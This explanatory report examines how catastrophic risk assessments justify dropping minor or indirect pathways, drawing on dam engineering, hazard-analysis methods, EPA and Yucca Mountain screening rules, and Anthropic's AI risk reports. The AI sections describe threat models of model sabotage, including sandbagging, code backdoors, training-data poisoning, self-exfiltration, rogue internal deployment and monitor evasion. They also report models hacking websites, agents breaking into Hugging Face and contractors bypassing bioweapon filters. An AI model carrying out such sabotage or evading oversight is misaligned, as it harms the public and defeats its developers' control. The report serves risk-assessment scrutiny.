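# Evidence Standards for Dismissing Minor Indirect Pathways in Catastrophic Risk Assessments

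## What it means to dismiss a pathway

A catastrophic risk assessment is a study of how a very large disaster could happen and how likely it is. Engineers write them for nuclear reactors, physicists have written them for particle colliders, and since 2025 artificial intelligence developers have published them for their own systems. Assessors always begin with more routes to disaster than they can study. They analyze a few closely and dismiss the others, often with no more than a sentence saying that these are too small to matter. The fields that have faced the question of how much evidence that sentence needs have not settled on one answer.

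"Catastrophic" has no agreed threshold. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses it to mean widespread and significant harm, and gives several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order as examples. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, uses the word in its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) for "the most severe potential harms from advanced AI", such as existential threats, and says it is not tying the word to any legal definition. The choice of threshold affects which pathways an assessment leaves out, since a threshold of several million deaths immediately excludes a chain of events that ends in ten thousand.

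A pathway is a chain of events leading from a hazard, or potential source of harm, to a catastrophic outcome. In an indirect pathway, the hazard causes harm only through intermediate events, other systems or other people's decisions. Chin gives the example of AI taking over so much work that it causes mass unemployment, which then leads to political breakdown. He calls this a second-order effect and remarks that writers on AI risk often neglect such effects. The boundary between direct and indirect pathways is partly a matter of convention, since Chin also describes a malicious person using an AI model to make a weapon as a direct pathway, even though it depends on a human decision.

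A hypothetical dam illustrates the difference. It holds back a reservoir above a town, and its operators open steel gates to release water when the level rises. In the direct pathway, a flood brings in more water than the open gates can release, the reservoir rises over the crest, and the water pouring down the far side washes the dam away.

The indirect pathway begins with a storm that the dam could easily have handled with its gates open. The storm brings down power lines, the grid fails across the valley, and the motors that lift the gates stop. Nobody has started the diesel generator since the last inspection, and the technician who knows how to use the hand crank is cut off by a flooded road. Although the concrete is sound, the water rises to the crest, and the town suffers the same harm it would have suffered in the great flood.

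### Three ways out of an assessment

Suppose the finished study of this dam covers only the flood. A reader cannot tell why the storm and the grid are missing. The team may not have thought of them. Or it may have ruled the pathway out of scope because the operator commissioned a study of the structure alone and left electricity to the grid company. Or it may have estimated the storm's contribution and judged it negligible.

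An assessment may leave out a pathway because the team judged its contribution negligible, decided it was out of scope, or overlooked it. In this report, "dismissal" means only the first, which engineers also call screening out. A dismissal is a claim about the size of the risk, so it can be true or false, and a reader can fairly ask for the evidence. Even a sensible decision about scope gives no information about how likely the pathway is, and neither does an oversight. Readers go wrong when they treat all three alike and take a pathway's absence as a sign that someone checked it.

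AI developers' reports contain examples or near-examples of each. In a February 2026 report on sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic considered threats that arise largely from the model's own actions and left aside those in which people's harmful intentions play a central role. This scope decision doesn't imply that human misuse is a small problem, and the company addresses misuse for chemical and biological weapons elsewhere.

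Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) clearly dismisses one way a model could corrupt the training data of its successors, which is by altering large quantities of data too subtly for anyone to detect. Anthropic does not expect acute harm from this because such data would be unlikely to outweigh ordinary training on any significant amount of clean data, though it concedes that its understanding of the area is "somewhat immature". The dismissal makes a claim about the size of the harm and gives a reason that a specialist could test.

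Oversights are harder to identify from outside. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, objected in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic may have overlooked this possibility, or considered it and thought it unimportant. If Anthropic did consider it, the company left no record that would let METR judge its reasons.

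A decision about scope can also implicitly dismiss a pathway. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi found it odd that Anthropic still excluded cyberattacks from its core threat models in August 2026, but acknowledged the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough. If that is why Anthropic excluded them, the decision depends on an estimate of severity, which needs support like any other estimate.

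### The basic tools

One standard way to set out a pathway is an event tree, which starts from one initiating event and branches forward wherever something could work or fail. For the dam, the initiating event is the storm, and the tree branches on whether the grid holds, whether the generator starts, and whether the technician arrives. Every route through the branches ends in an outcome.

A fault tree runs in the opposite direction. The engineer writes the unwanted result at the top, here "the gates do not open", and works down through the combinations of failures that could produce it. Power is lost only if both the grid and the generator fail, so those two failures sit under an "and". Either a jammed hinge or a loss of power with nobody at the crank is enough to keep the gates shut, so those sit under an "or".

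To put numbers on either tree, the engineer needs conditional probabilities. A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has already happened. Write S for the storm, G for the grid failing and D for the diesel generator failing. The probability of all three together is

P(S and G and D) = P(S) × P(G given S) × P(D given S and G).

People get the middle factor wrong when they use the grid's failure rate on an ordinary day. That rate is far too low, because the storm that fills the reservoir also pulls down the lines. Engineers call this a common cause, meaning one event that makes several safeguards fail together.

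Where records are lacking, assessors turn to expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting probability estimates from specialists. The organisers ask several specialists the same precisely worded question, often separately at first so that the most senior person does not sway the others, and then compare or combine the answers. The results depend a good deal on whom they ask and how they word the question.

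A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Someone has to define "safe enough" before anyone can judge whether the argument succeeds.

These tools operate only on what the assessors put into them. If no one draws the branch for the grid, the event tree still yields a plausible-looking total.

### Why anything gets left out, and why indirect pathways go first

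No assessment can analyse every pathway, because each branch of an event tree splits into further branches without a natural end. If a generator fails, for example, analysts can ask why it failed and then who last serviced it. Completeness would also do harm even if it were possible, because a reader faced with a thousand branches loses sight of the flood that may account for most of the danger. Even selective assessments are long. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 runs to 186 pages, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026).

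So assessors have to exclude some pathways, but a wrong exclusion isn't visible in the final figure. If the dam's engineers overestimate the flood, a reviewer can find the mistake in the calculation and dispute it. If they wrongly leave out the grid, the total is slightly too low but looks just as precise, and a reviewer would have to notice that the grid is missing.

Analysts are most likely to dismiss indirect pathways, partly because these involve many steps. Each added step multiplies the estimate by a number below one, so a six-step scenario looks extremely improbable. But the details that lower the estimate often don't affect the outcome. The gates would stay shut however the generator failed, and whether a blocked road or illness kept the technician away. An estimate for one specific sequence of events therefore leaves out other sequences that belong to the same pathway.

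There is also less data on indirect pathways. The dam's owner may have decades of river levels on file, but nobody has kept a record of how often backup generators fail during storms that also cut grid power. The chain also crosses organisations, since the gates belong to the dam operator, the lines to the grid company and the road to the county. Each can correctly say that its own part is reliable, but nobody is responsible for assessing what happens when the parts fail on the same night.

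Something similar happens when an AI developer considers harm outside the company. Anthropic acknowledged in February that it is much less able to monitor its models at other companies and in governments than in-house, and it based its expectations about the models' behaviour there on "a few very lightweight assessments". Such thin evidence is a poor guide to the size of the risk, because it may be thin either because there is little to find or because the developer can observe so little.

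Anthropic did keep those pathways in its analysis, however, and its February report shows that assessors do not always neglect indirect pathways. The report covers eight pathways by which a model could sabotage the work of an organisation that relies on it. None of them kills anyone directly, but each ends in an outcome that would make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic explains in a footnote how to weigh such an outcome. If a global catastrophe has probability *p* and would do harm *H*, its expected harm is *p* × *H*. A model whose sabotage raises that probability by half adds 0.5 × *p* × *H*, so the sabotage carries about half the expected harm of the catastrophe. By this calculation, being indirect is no reason to leave a contribution out, since an indirect contribution can be among the largest items in the assessment.

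### Risk reports and their verbal ratings

A risk report is a developer's published assessment of the catastrophic risk from its AI systems, with the evidence and argument for its conclusion. Anthropic's series began in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report covered the situation as of that summer, focusing on the model Claude Opus 4, and found a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of misaligned autonomous actions contributing significantly to a later catastrophe. Misaligned actions are, roughly, those that serve aims the model's developers did not intend.

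The title deliberately avoids the term "safety case" because the report describes the level of risk its writers believed existed, rather than arguing that Anthropic had met a level fixed in advance. That choice is candid, but it leaves no threshold against which to judge the conclusion.

The February 2026 report was the first under a new version of Anthropic's policy. It covered four threats rather than just sabotage, and all of Anthropic's activities, including its safeguards, rather than one model. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, welcomed the transparency of such reports but noted that they still depend largely on what the company says about itself. Anthropic summarized its findings on the four threats as follows:

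| Threat | Anthropic's rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by an AI model with access to an organisation's systems | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |

None of these words comes with a probability. Anthropic had given an illustrative figure for the size of the harm that concerned it, an increase of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, but it gave no figure for the chance that its models would cause such an increase.

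An author who calls the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible" has declined to dismiss it, and would owe readers an explanation if the next report left it out. The phrase also has a rough upper limit. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains the phrase by quoting Anthropic's statement that its models "do not pose a significant risk" of this kind. The risk therefore lies somewhere above negligible and below significant, but neither limit has a numerical value. One reader may have a chance of one in a thousand in mind and another one in a million, and both can accept the description. When METR (2026) agreed in March that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", it agreed with Anthropic's wording, but we don't know whether the two organisations had similar probabilities in mind.

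Ratings in words have an order, so a change from one to another should be informative. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August raised misalignment in high-stakes settings, the successor to the sabotage category, to "low". Both ai.rud.is and The Next Web, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, described this as a rise from "very low". But the February table rated automated research "very low" and added "but not negligible" to that rating for sabotage. Without a published scale, readers can't tell whether the added words mark a separate step or are only a caution.

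It is also unclear whether the risk changed or only Anthropic's certainty about it. According to thezvi, Anthropic's individual claims in August supported a rating of "very low", but the company chose "low" because its uncertainty had grown. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, quoted the company as less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model, since its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability. The word "low" then describes both the risk and how well Anthropic understands it. In February, Anthropic had kept the two separate for novel weapons, which seems to me the better practice.

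The weapons ratings are a harder case. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 until April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping to build biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats. The February rating for known types of weapon fell within that period. If Anthropic had given a probability, or even an upper limit, outsiders could ask whether the missing filters raised the true risk above it. It is hard to tell whether "very low but not negligible" was wrong, because the phrase might still be accurate after this discovery or a much worse one.

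There is a decent argument for using words instead of numbers, because no one has a record of AI catastrophes to count and a figure such as one in forty thousand would suggest knowledge that nobody has. But an author who cannot defend a single figure can often defend a wide range, which is specific enough for a reader to disagree with.

In February, Anthropic listed circumstances that would put its sabotage assessment in doubt. One is a new method that lets a model fail less than half as often as Claude Opus 4.6 on any of the tests of sabotage ability, provided that the gain looks genuine. Another is a new model whose reasoning has improved by at least as much as the leading models improved in three months of early 2025. Outsiders with the right access could check both conditions, but they couldn't use either to determine how large the original risk was.

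## Listing pathways and accounting for those not listed

An assessment starts with a list of pathways, because assessors can't rate a pathway they haven't identified. Safety engineers have been developing methods for making such lists for most of a century. Four are in wide use, and each misses a different kind of pathway.

### How analysts draw up a list

The standard method in the chemical industry is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which the British company ICI developed in the 1960s. A team divides the plant into small sections and writes down what each section should do. It then applies a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse", to quantities like flow, pressure and level. This produces deviations such as "no flow", and for each one the team asks what could cause it, what would follow, and which safeguards already exist.

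When the team at the dam considers "no flow" through the gates, they readily identify a loss of power at the motors. They list "grid failure" as a cause and "diesel generator, hand crank" as safeguards, then usually move to the next row. The basic procedure doesn't require them to ask whether the cause of a deviation also disables the safeguards against it, though a good team leader will ask anyway. Without that question, they may well miss the flooded road that keeps the technician from reaching the crank.

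Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which came out of American military engineering in the 1940s, begins with a list of a system's parts. For each part, engineers write down the ways it can fail, how each failure would affect the whole system, and how anyone would notice it. Many teams then score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores for a maximum of 1,000. These teams do no further work on the failures with the lowest totals.

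If the dam's generator fails to start while the grid is up, the gates still open, so that row gets a low score. The row for a grid failure also gets a low score, because it assumes the generator starts. Both failures together would flood the town, but no row covers them, so the team has dismissed the combination without deciding to.

Some disasters involve no failed part, so an engineer working from a parts list can miss the pathways that lead to them. Suppose a second dam stands upstream, under a different owner. In heavy rain its operators release water to keep it from overtopping, as their rulebook requires, and report the release by email to an office that is empty at night. At the downstream dam, the sensors and motors work properly. The operator opens the gates when the water reaches the level given in her instructions, but on this night that is two hours too late.

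System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) suits such cases better. Nancy Leveson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it because they thought accidents often come from poor control rather than broken parts. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. For each command, they ask what happens if the controller doesn't give it, gives it when it would do harm, gives it too early, too late or out of order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Then they work out why a sensible controller might do that. They would soon consider the possibility that the operator opens the gates too late, and they could see the reason on the diagram, where no arrow runs from the upstream dam to the operator.

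STPA produces no probabilities, though, and its results depend on the quality of the diagram. It is also less useful for hazards that nobody controls, such as a landslide into the reservoir. People who assess underground stores for nuclear waste deal with such hazards by using catalogues of features, events and processes. A feature is a standing condition such as a fault in the rock, an event is something brief such as an earthquake, and a process is something slow such as corrosion. The assessors start from a general catalogue, such as the international one that the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency maintains, and record whether they keep each entry and why. They then combine the kept entries into scenarios. Some regulators give this step legal force.

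A catalogue records what earlier projects learned, so it probably includes the landslide. Combinations are harder to cover because there are so many of them. Two hundred entries make 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million sets of three, and the dam losing its grid power, generator and road on the same night is one of those sets of three.

### Why no list is provably full

Using several methods to list pathways helps because they miss different things. But each method checks the list against a description of the system, such as a plant drawing, parts list, control diagram or catalogue. Even a team that can show it has gone through the whole description can't show that the description contains everything that matters, because that would require comparing it with a fuller description, which could also be incomplete.

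There is a cheap way to make any list logically complete, which is to add an entry for everything else. The total risk is then

R(total) = R(listed) + R(residual),

and someone has to say how large the residual term is. An assessor who publishes only the listed part, and calls it the total, has in effect set the residual at zero.

As an assessor reduces the risk from listed pathways, unlisted ones make up more of the total. If the yearly chance of a catastrophic flood at the dam is 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster by all unlisted pathways might be 1 in 100,000. The owner then builds a larger spillway, which cuts the flood risk to 1 in a million. The flood is now a hundred times less likely, but the total risk has fallen only tenfold, from 11 in 100,000 to 1.1 in 100,000. About 90% of the remaining risk comes from unlisted pathways, for which the owner has the worst evidence.

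Analysts can get some grip on what they have missed by borrowing a method from biologists who count fish. Two teams draw up lists without talking to each other. If one finds *a* pathways, the other finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated number of pathways in existence is

N ≈ (*a* × *b*) / *m*.

If two teams list 20 and 15 pathways, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 30. The second team found half of the first team's pathways, which suggests that its 15 are about half of all the pathways there are. Together the teams listed 25 different pathways, so by this estimate both missed about five. Teams nearly always have similar training and therefore similar blind spots, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate also doesn't account for how much each pathway matters, and one of the missing five could matter more than the other 29 combined.

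Past incidents provide another check on the residual. If a good share of them came by pathways that earlier lists left out, assessors should assign the residual a sizeable number, however complete they think their current list is.

### Nine pathways, then eight, then six

In the report on its 2025 pilot, Anthropic (2025) named nine pathways by which its model Claude Opus 4 could contribute to a later catastrophe. The model could deliberately do safety research badly (sandbagging) or spoil a few well-chosen experiments. It could plant weaknesses in code for later models to exploit, or corrupt those models' training data. It could leak the company's secrets, copy itself to an outside server, or keep an unsupervised copy running on the company's own machines. It could also sabotage research at other AI developers or manipulate decisions inside major governments.

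The chapter does not describe a hazard analysis procedure, such as HAZOP or STPA, for producing this list. Anthropic expected the nine pathways to be "sufficiently representative", meaning that a strong case against each would give reasonably high assurance overall. This treats the nine as a sample, so they have to cover the range of possible pathways. Readers can check this coverage using Anthropic's ratings of how often the model would have to misbehave in each pathway and how difficult the hardest act would be.

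Those ratings matter because Anthropic's general evidence was strongest against plans that were difficult or needed many repetitions. Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, so a long secret campaign would probably have been discovered. That evidence is weaker against leaks, because leaking a file takes one easy act. Anthropic called leaks the least well mitigated of the nine pathways and the most likely to lead to a significant incident. It had run a small test of 11 invented scenarios, ten times each, in which the model found apparent evidence of severe wrongdoing at an AI developer. The model never leaked anything, but Anthropic conceded that its methods were far from ruling out a rare leak.

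Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 no longer lists leaks as a pathway. It keeps the other eight in nearly the same words, and its chapter on pathways gives no reason for the omission.

A reader of the pilot can guess why leaks were dismissed. Anthropic wrote that a leak would contribute much less to catastrophe than the more direct pathways, and that the harm depended on the disputable assumption that the company's commercial success makes the world safer. Low consequence is a reasonable ground for dismissal. But in the same passage, Anthropic said it had no confident ranking of the pathways once it considered both likelihood and severity, so it had no basis for treating leaks as the smallest. Anthropic may have learned something between October and February that settled the question, but it could have said so in one sentence.

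The omission also left the sample unbalanced. Leaks were the only pathway that Anthropic had rated low in both frequency and difficulty. Without them, no entry on the February list clearly represents harm from a single easy act, although the "varied" rating for sabotage at other developers may cover such acts. According to the pilot, its general evidence gave less reassurance against this kind of harm.

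Two months later, Anthropic shortened the list again. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the model Claude Mythos Preview, lists six pathways and leaves out the two that concern other organisations. This time the company explained that only a small set of customers had access to the model, which reduced the risk from outside use so far that Anthropic did not consider it. This reason is open to dispute, since a single customer that is itself an AI developer might be enough to create the risk. But it is specific enough to examine, and it clearly stops applying once the model is generally released. When Anthropic assessed newer models in August, it restored both pathways but still left out leaks.

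Anthropic removed further pathways by changing its definition of the threat. In February it had counted innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations among the possible causes of sabotage. In April it excluded "honest mistakes" from the threat model but kept harmful side effects of misaligned acts. The blogger thezvi objected to the exclusion when it reappeared in August. He pointed to the failures at OpenAI that led up to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Most of the harm he saw there was incidental to the agents' goals. STPA is meant to find incidental harm, which an analyst who starts from a list of bad intentions will tend to miss.

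### The August 2026 decomposition

Anthropic's August report supplies an entry for everything else. It starts from the total expected harm that misaligned computations would cause after safeguards have done their work. A computation counts as misaligned, roughly, if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it clearly objectionable and if it could influence what the model does. Anthropic then splits the total three ways. Write C for harm from naturally arising misalignment that works through one of the eight pathways, U for naturally arising misalignment that works through any other, and E for misalignment that a person or another AI engineered deliberately:

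R = C + U + E.

The covered term splits further, by type of misalignment. Some types are already known. Unknown misalignment is either pervasive, so that it would appear across a broad range of inputs, or context-dependent, so that it appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each type *i*, as thezvi sets out the claims, the harm is a product of three factors:

C = sum over *i* of *pᵢ* × *hᵢ* × *mᵢ*,

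where *p* is the probability that this type occurs, *h* the expected harm if it does, and *m* the fraction of that harm which safeguards fail to prevent.

The formula shows which factors the argument depends on for each type of misalignment. Anthropic has seen known misalignment in its models, so *p* is high and the case depends on low harm and good mitigation. For pervasive unknown misalignment, the case depends on a low *p*. Anthropic considers this misalignment very unlikely, but claims only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to stop the resulting harm. thezvi doubts even that, reasoning that misalignment which has spread everywhere unnoticed has already evaded the safeguards. He also calls the equations accounting identities, which are true whatever the facts and useful only if someone can estimate the terms.

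Anthropic makes a series of separate claims for the covered term but only one for the uncovered term U, Claim 7, which is that its threat modelling is sufficient. In substance, Anthropic argues that it has thought carefully about how misalignment could play out, that the eight pathways cover the possibilities it can think of, and that it has a strong case on each. The obvious objection is that this claim rests on careful thought, which also produced the earlier lists, and those changed twice in six months. The claim also matters beyond U because, on thezvi's reading, Anthropic relies on it again when it argues that it would catch a model copying itself out or running unsupervised.

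thezvi has a sharper version. Engineers who train a machine-learning system set some of their data aside and test the system only on that, because good results on examples it has already learned from prove little. A company that names eight threats and then builds defences against those eight has, in his view, tested itself on the training data. One detail of the monitoring supports him. According to the passages he quotes, the AI models that watch over internal use look for deception, weakened security and attempts to escape observation, and also for anything that contributes to one of the eight pathways. At least part of the defence therefore took its shape from the list.

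The best reply is that the safeguards don't depend on the list being complete. Anthropic has never claimed that it is. In the pilot, it said it did not believe anyone deeply understood the space of such risks, and argued instead that its evidence would largely cover any severe sabotage pathway. Suppose a model quietly slanted its hiring advice so that careful engineers never joined the company, a pathway no report lists. The model would have to do this repeatedly, in writing, and with some consistent aim, so audits of its tendencies and monitoring of its reasoning apply to this as much as to sandbagging. On this view, the eight pathways are worked examples, and the assurance comes from safeguards that apply to all of them.

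This is a good reply for pathways that resemble the listed ones, but it is weaker for a single easy act, as the history of the leak pathway shows. It also assumes that general monitoring works where nobody expected trouble, and the record there is poor. thezvi notes that Anthropic's models had unintended open internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only through a retrospective review prompted by the events at OpenAI.

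Anthropic's own wording also changed. Its 2025 claim was about any severe sabotage pathway. In February 2026, Anthropic said that the listed pathways, together with others that share their risk factors and mitigations, cover "the vast majority of relevant risk". Anthropic thereby acknowledged that other pathways carry some risk, but claimed a limit on how much. If "the vast majority" means at least nine tenths, those other pathways account for at most a tenth of the relevant risk. Anthropic offers no evidence for that limit, and it is hard to imagine what the evidence would be.

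On the remaining pathway, E, Anthropic argues that planting a capable hidden flaw without detection is difficult, and that few people who could do it would want a catastrophe. thezvi replies that someone could plant a flaw for one purpose and cause a much worse result that they never wanted. If so, the argument about motive doesn't cover the indirect route to catastrophe. In February, Anthropic had acknowledged that its mitigations might work less well against data poisoned by a skilled adversary, because such data could contain detailed instructions on what to do and how to coordinate.

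All three terms in the sum are expected harms, so none can be negative and the total is at least as large as the largest term. Anthropic rates E as "low". As thezvi points out, the total then can't be lower than "low", provided the word has the same meaning in both places. Anthropic presented its overall rating of "low" as the cautious choice, although its own decomposition ruled out a lower one.

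### A surface missing from the February assessment

A list of pathways can be checked against a real case, the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters that ended in April 2026. The gap affected all traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test the models, which The Next Web puts at roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but often without screening that could stop even the less capable group of attackers Anthropic defines. The vast majority of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

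The cause was a flag, intended for internal use at Anthropic, that switched off both blocking and logging. Contractor traffic carried the flag, so the filter did not act and no records went to reviewers who might have noticed. This was a common-cause failure because one error disabled both the safeguard and the means of discovering that it was off.

An STPA team would normally ask what happens if the filter fails to block and what information would reveal the failure. But the team would have needed to include the contractor platforms in its diagram, because no method finds a pathway through a part of the system that the analysts left out. Anthropic now writes that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

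After finding the gap, Anthropic ran its model Claude Sonnet 5 over every message humans had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get dangerous answers. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of possibly dual-use conversations and no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk.

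That is fairly reassuring about the 62, but less so about the 378 flagged transcripts that, by subtraction, came from red-teaming. Anthropic says in a footnote that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors before April 2026, and The Next Web adds that a red-teaming role would have been enough. That attacker's transcripts would look like the others in the red-teaming group, of which staff read about one in thirteen.

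Anthropic nevertheless now rates the risk that its models posed in February as "low", up from "very low but not negligible" in the February table. The Next Web gives the earlier published rating as "very low". ai.rud.is says the change applies to known types of chemical and biological weapons and calls it a "quiet retroactive downgrade". This change is separate from the rise in the misalignment rating, which Axios reported that Anthropic attributed to cybersecurity incidents.

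Raising the rating was consistent with a search that found no clear misuse, because the search could only show whether anyone had used the gap, and the gap was a risk even if no one had. Anthropic also concluded that the discovery makes "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely, which increased the residual in the equation above. After an outside tip the same month, April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, which let them reach Mythos Preview without the blocking filters for about two weeks. The February assessment had left out the surface where both failures occurred.

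### An exclusion under its own heading

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a narrower subject and defines its scope. It is a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month. It concerns rogue deployment, which is close to one of Anthropic's eight pathways, the unsupervised copy on the company's own machines. METR's announcement, reposted by Backlist as *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, describes the focus as agents that intentionally cause harm within an AI company. METR organised its findings by means, motive and opportunity.

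METR's original report has a section on the indirect undermining of human control, marked as not in scope. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), a machine-generated summary that should be treated with care, says METR mainly found that agents in early 2026 plausibly had what they needed to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them highly robust. The summary adds that METR explicitly excluded indirect undermining, which the summary describes as arguably the most important near-term risk.

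If the category METR excluded covers quietly undermining safety research, as its name suggests, then METR left out much of what Anthropic analysed. That would not be a fault in a one-month pilot, because leaving a pathway out of scope is not an estimate of its risk. METR gave the exclusion its own heading, so readers who want the total risk know to look elsewhere for the indirect part. Readers of Anthropic's February report, however, would have had to compare it with last year's list to notice that it had dropped leaks.

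## Screening rules in nuclear and contaminated-site assessment

Anthropic dropped leaks from its list of pathways without giving a reason. Under US federal guidance from 1989, an assessor who drops a pathway at a toxic waste site should give a written reason. US nuclear regulators go further and include numerical criteria in their rules. Screening rules make sense because most items on an assessor's list are negligible, but nuclear engineers have also dismissed fires and tsunamis that were not negligible.

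### Contaminated sites

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs Superfund, a programme for cleaning up the country's worst abandoned waste sites. *Risk Assessment Guidance for Superfund* (1989) is EPA's manual for estimating the danger to people on or near a site. EPA labelled Part A of the manual "interim final" but still lists the 1989 edition. The manual is guidance rather than law, so an assessor can depart from it.

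In the manual, a pathway is the route a chemical takes from its source to a person. It is complete if there is a source, a place where people can come into contact with the chemical, and a way for them to swallow it, breathe it or absorb it through the skin. For example, a pathway is complete if solvent leaks from a buried drum, groundwater carries it to a well, and a family drinks the water. If nobody can reach the water, the pathway is incomplete and needs no estimate. EPA says an assessor should not conclude that a pathway is incomplete because health officials tested the residents and found no trace of the chemical.

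Every complete pathway goes forward to further evaluation unless the assessor has a sound justification for dropping it. EPA accepts these grounds:

- the exposure is much less than the exposure from another pathway that involves the same medium, such as water or soil, at the same place;
- the potential size of the exposure is low;
- the exposure is very unlikely, and the risks that come with it are not high.

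EPA makes an exception for catastrophes, which the assessor should evaluate even if they are very unlikely. The assessor should consult the EPA manager responsible for the site before excluding any pathway from the calculations, and should clearly explain any exclusion in the written assessment.

The conditions for comparing pathways matter. Suppose the family also washes in the well water and absorbs a hundredth as much solvent that way as by drinking it. Leaving out the washing lowers the estimate by about 1%, and a cleanup that makes the water safe to drink will probably make it safe to wash in. Neither point holds if the small exposure comes from dust blowing into a school across the road, because other people breathe the dust and treating the well doesn't reduce their exposure.

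EPA does not define "much less" or "low" numerically and leaves the decision to professional judgment, so two competent assessors could disagree about the same pathway. But EPA does not include a lack of data among the grounds for excluding a pathway. When an assessor has too little information to calculate an exposure, EPA wants the assessor to keep the pathway in the assessment, discuss it qualitatively, and count it among the uncertainties.

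Most dismissals at these sites are probably right. According to EPA's *Selecting Exposure Routes and Contaminants of Concern by Risk-Based Screening*, laboratories test most samples for 103 standard substances, but a few contaminants and a few routes of exposure dominate the assessment at most sites.

A good rule for dropping pathways doesn't help if the assessment method leaves one out from the start. EPA decides which sites join its national priority list mainly by a scoring formula called the Hazard Ranking System. The formula used to have no term for subsurface intrusion, in which vapour from polluted soil or groundwater seeps up through a building's foundations and people breathe it indoors. EPA added one in *Addition of a Subsurface Intrusion Component to the Hazard Ranking System* (2017), and conceded that without it the system "omits a known pathway of human exposure". The omission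 had the same effect as dismissing the pathway at every site in the country, but no assessor had to justify it.

### Yucca Mountain and the meteorite

Yucca Mountain is a ridge in Nevada where the US government planned to bury spent reactor fuel. The Department of Energy applied for a licence in 2008 and the project lost its funding soon afterwards, but the rules for it are still in force. They require the department to forecast the radiation dose to people nearby for 10,000 years after it closes the repository, and for much longer after that. The department started its forecast from a catalogue of several hundred features, events and processes.

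The rules include a probability cut-off. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Limits on performance assessments* (2010), the department's assessment "shall not include" very unlikely events, meaning those with less than one chance in 100 million of occurring in a year. An older wording from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, gives the same limit as one chance in 10,000 over 10,000 years:

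10⁻⁴ ÷ 10⁴ years = 10⁻⁸ per year.

For anything more likely, the department must evaluate an item in detail if omitting it would significantly change the size and timing of the doses or releases, according to the text that FindLaw gives as current in January 2025. The department can't know this without at least a rough estimate of the effect, so it can't dismiss an item by mere assertion. CustomsMobile's copy, dated February 2026, has the same requirement that the department give a technical basis "for either inclusion or exclusion".

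Developers need a reason to include a process because some processes, such as the trapping of plutonium by minerals in the rock, make a repository look safer. Including one of these without evidence would lower the calculated dose, just as leaving out an earthquake would.

Meteorite impact had its own entry in the catalogue, and the department excluded it because of its low probability. A rough calculation shows why. A meteorite would do most harm if its crater reached the tunnels, about 300 metres down, and a stony object needs to be something like 100 metres across to dig that deep. For the number of such objects, there is a formula in Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues (2026), in *Screening of Other External Hazards in Generation III+ and Generation IV Nuclear*, power plants. Objects wider than *L* kilometres hit the Earth with a frequency of

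1.8368 × 10⁻⁶ × *L*^(−2.354) per year.

For *L* = 0.1, this gives about 4 × 10⁻⁴ impacts per year, or one every 2,400 years. With a generous target area of 20 square kilometres, out of the Earth's 510 million, the chance of an impact on the repository is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ per year, some 600 times below the cut-off. The object's size is the least certain number here, but even if 25 metres were enough, the chance would still be more than 20 times below the cut-off, so the dismissal doesn't require a precise estimate.

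The probability of volcanic disruption was much closer to the cut-off. The department asked ten specialists how likely it was that rising magma would cut through the repository, and their average was a little under two chances in 100 million per year. The range they considered plausible extended from well below the cut-off to above it. Because the average was just above the cut-off, the department had to model what the magma would do to the waste containers, and volcanic disruption became one of the largest contributors to the doses it calculated. If the specialists' average had been slightly lower, the department would have had to leave the event out, however severe its effects.

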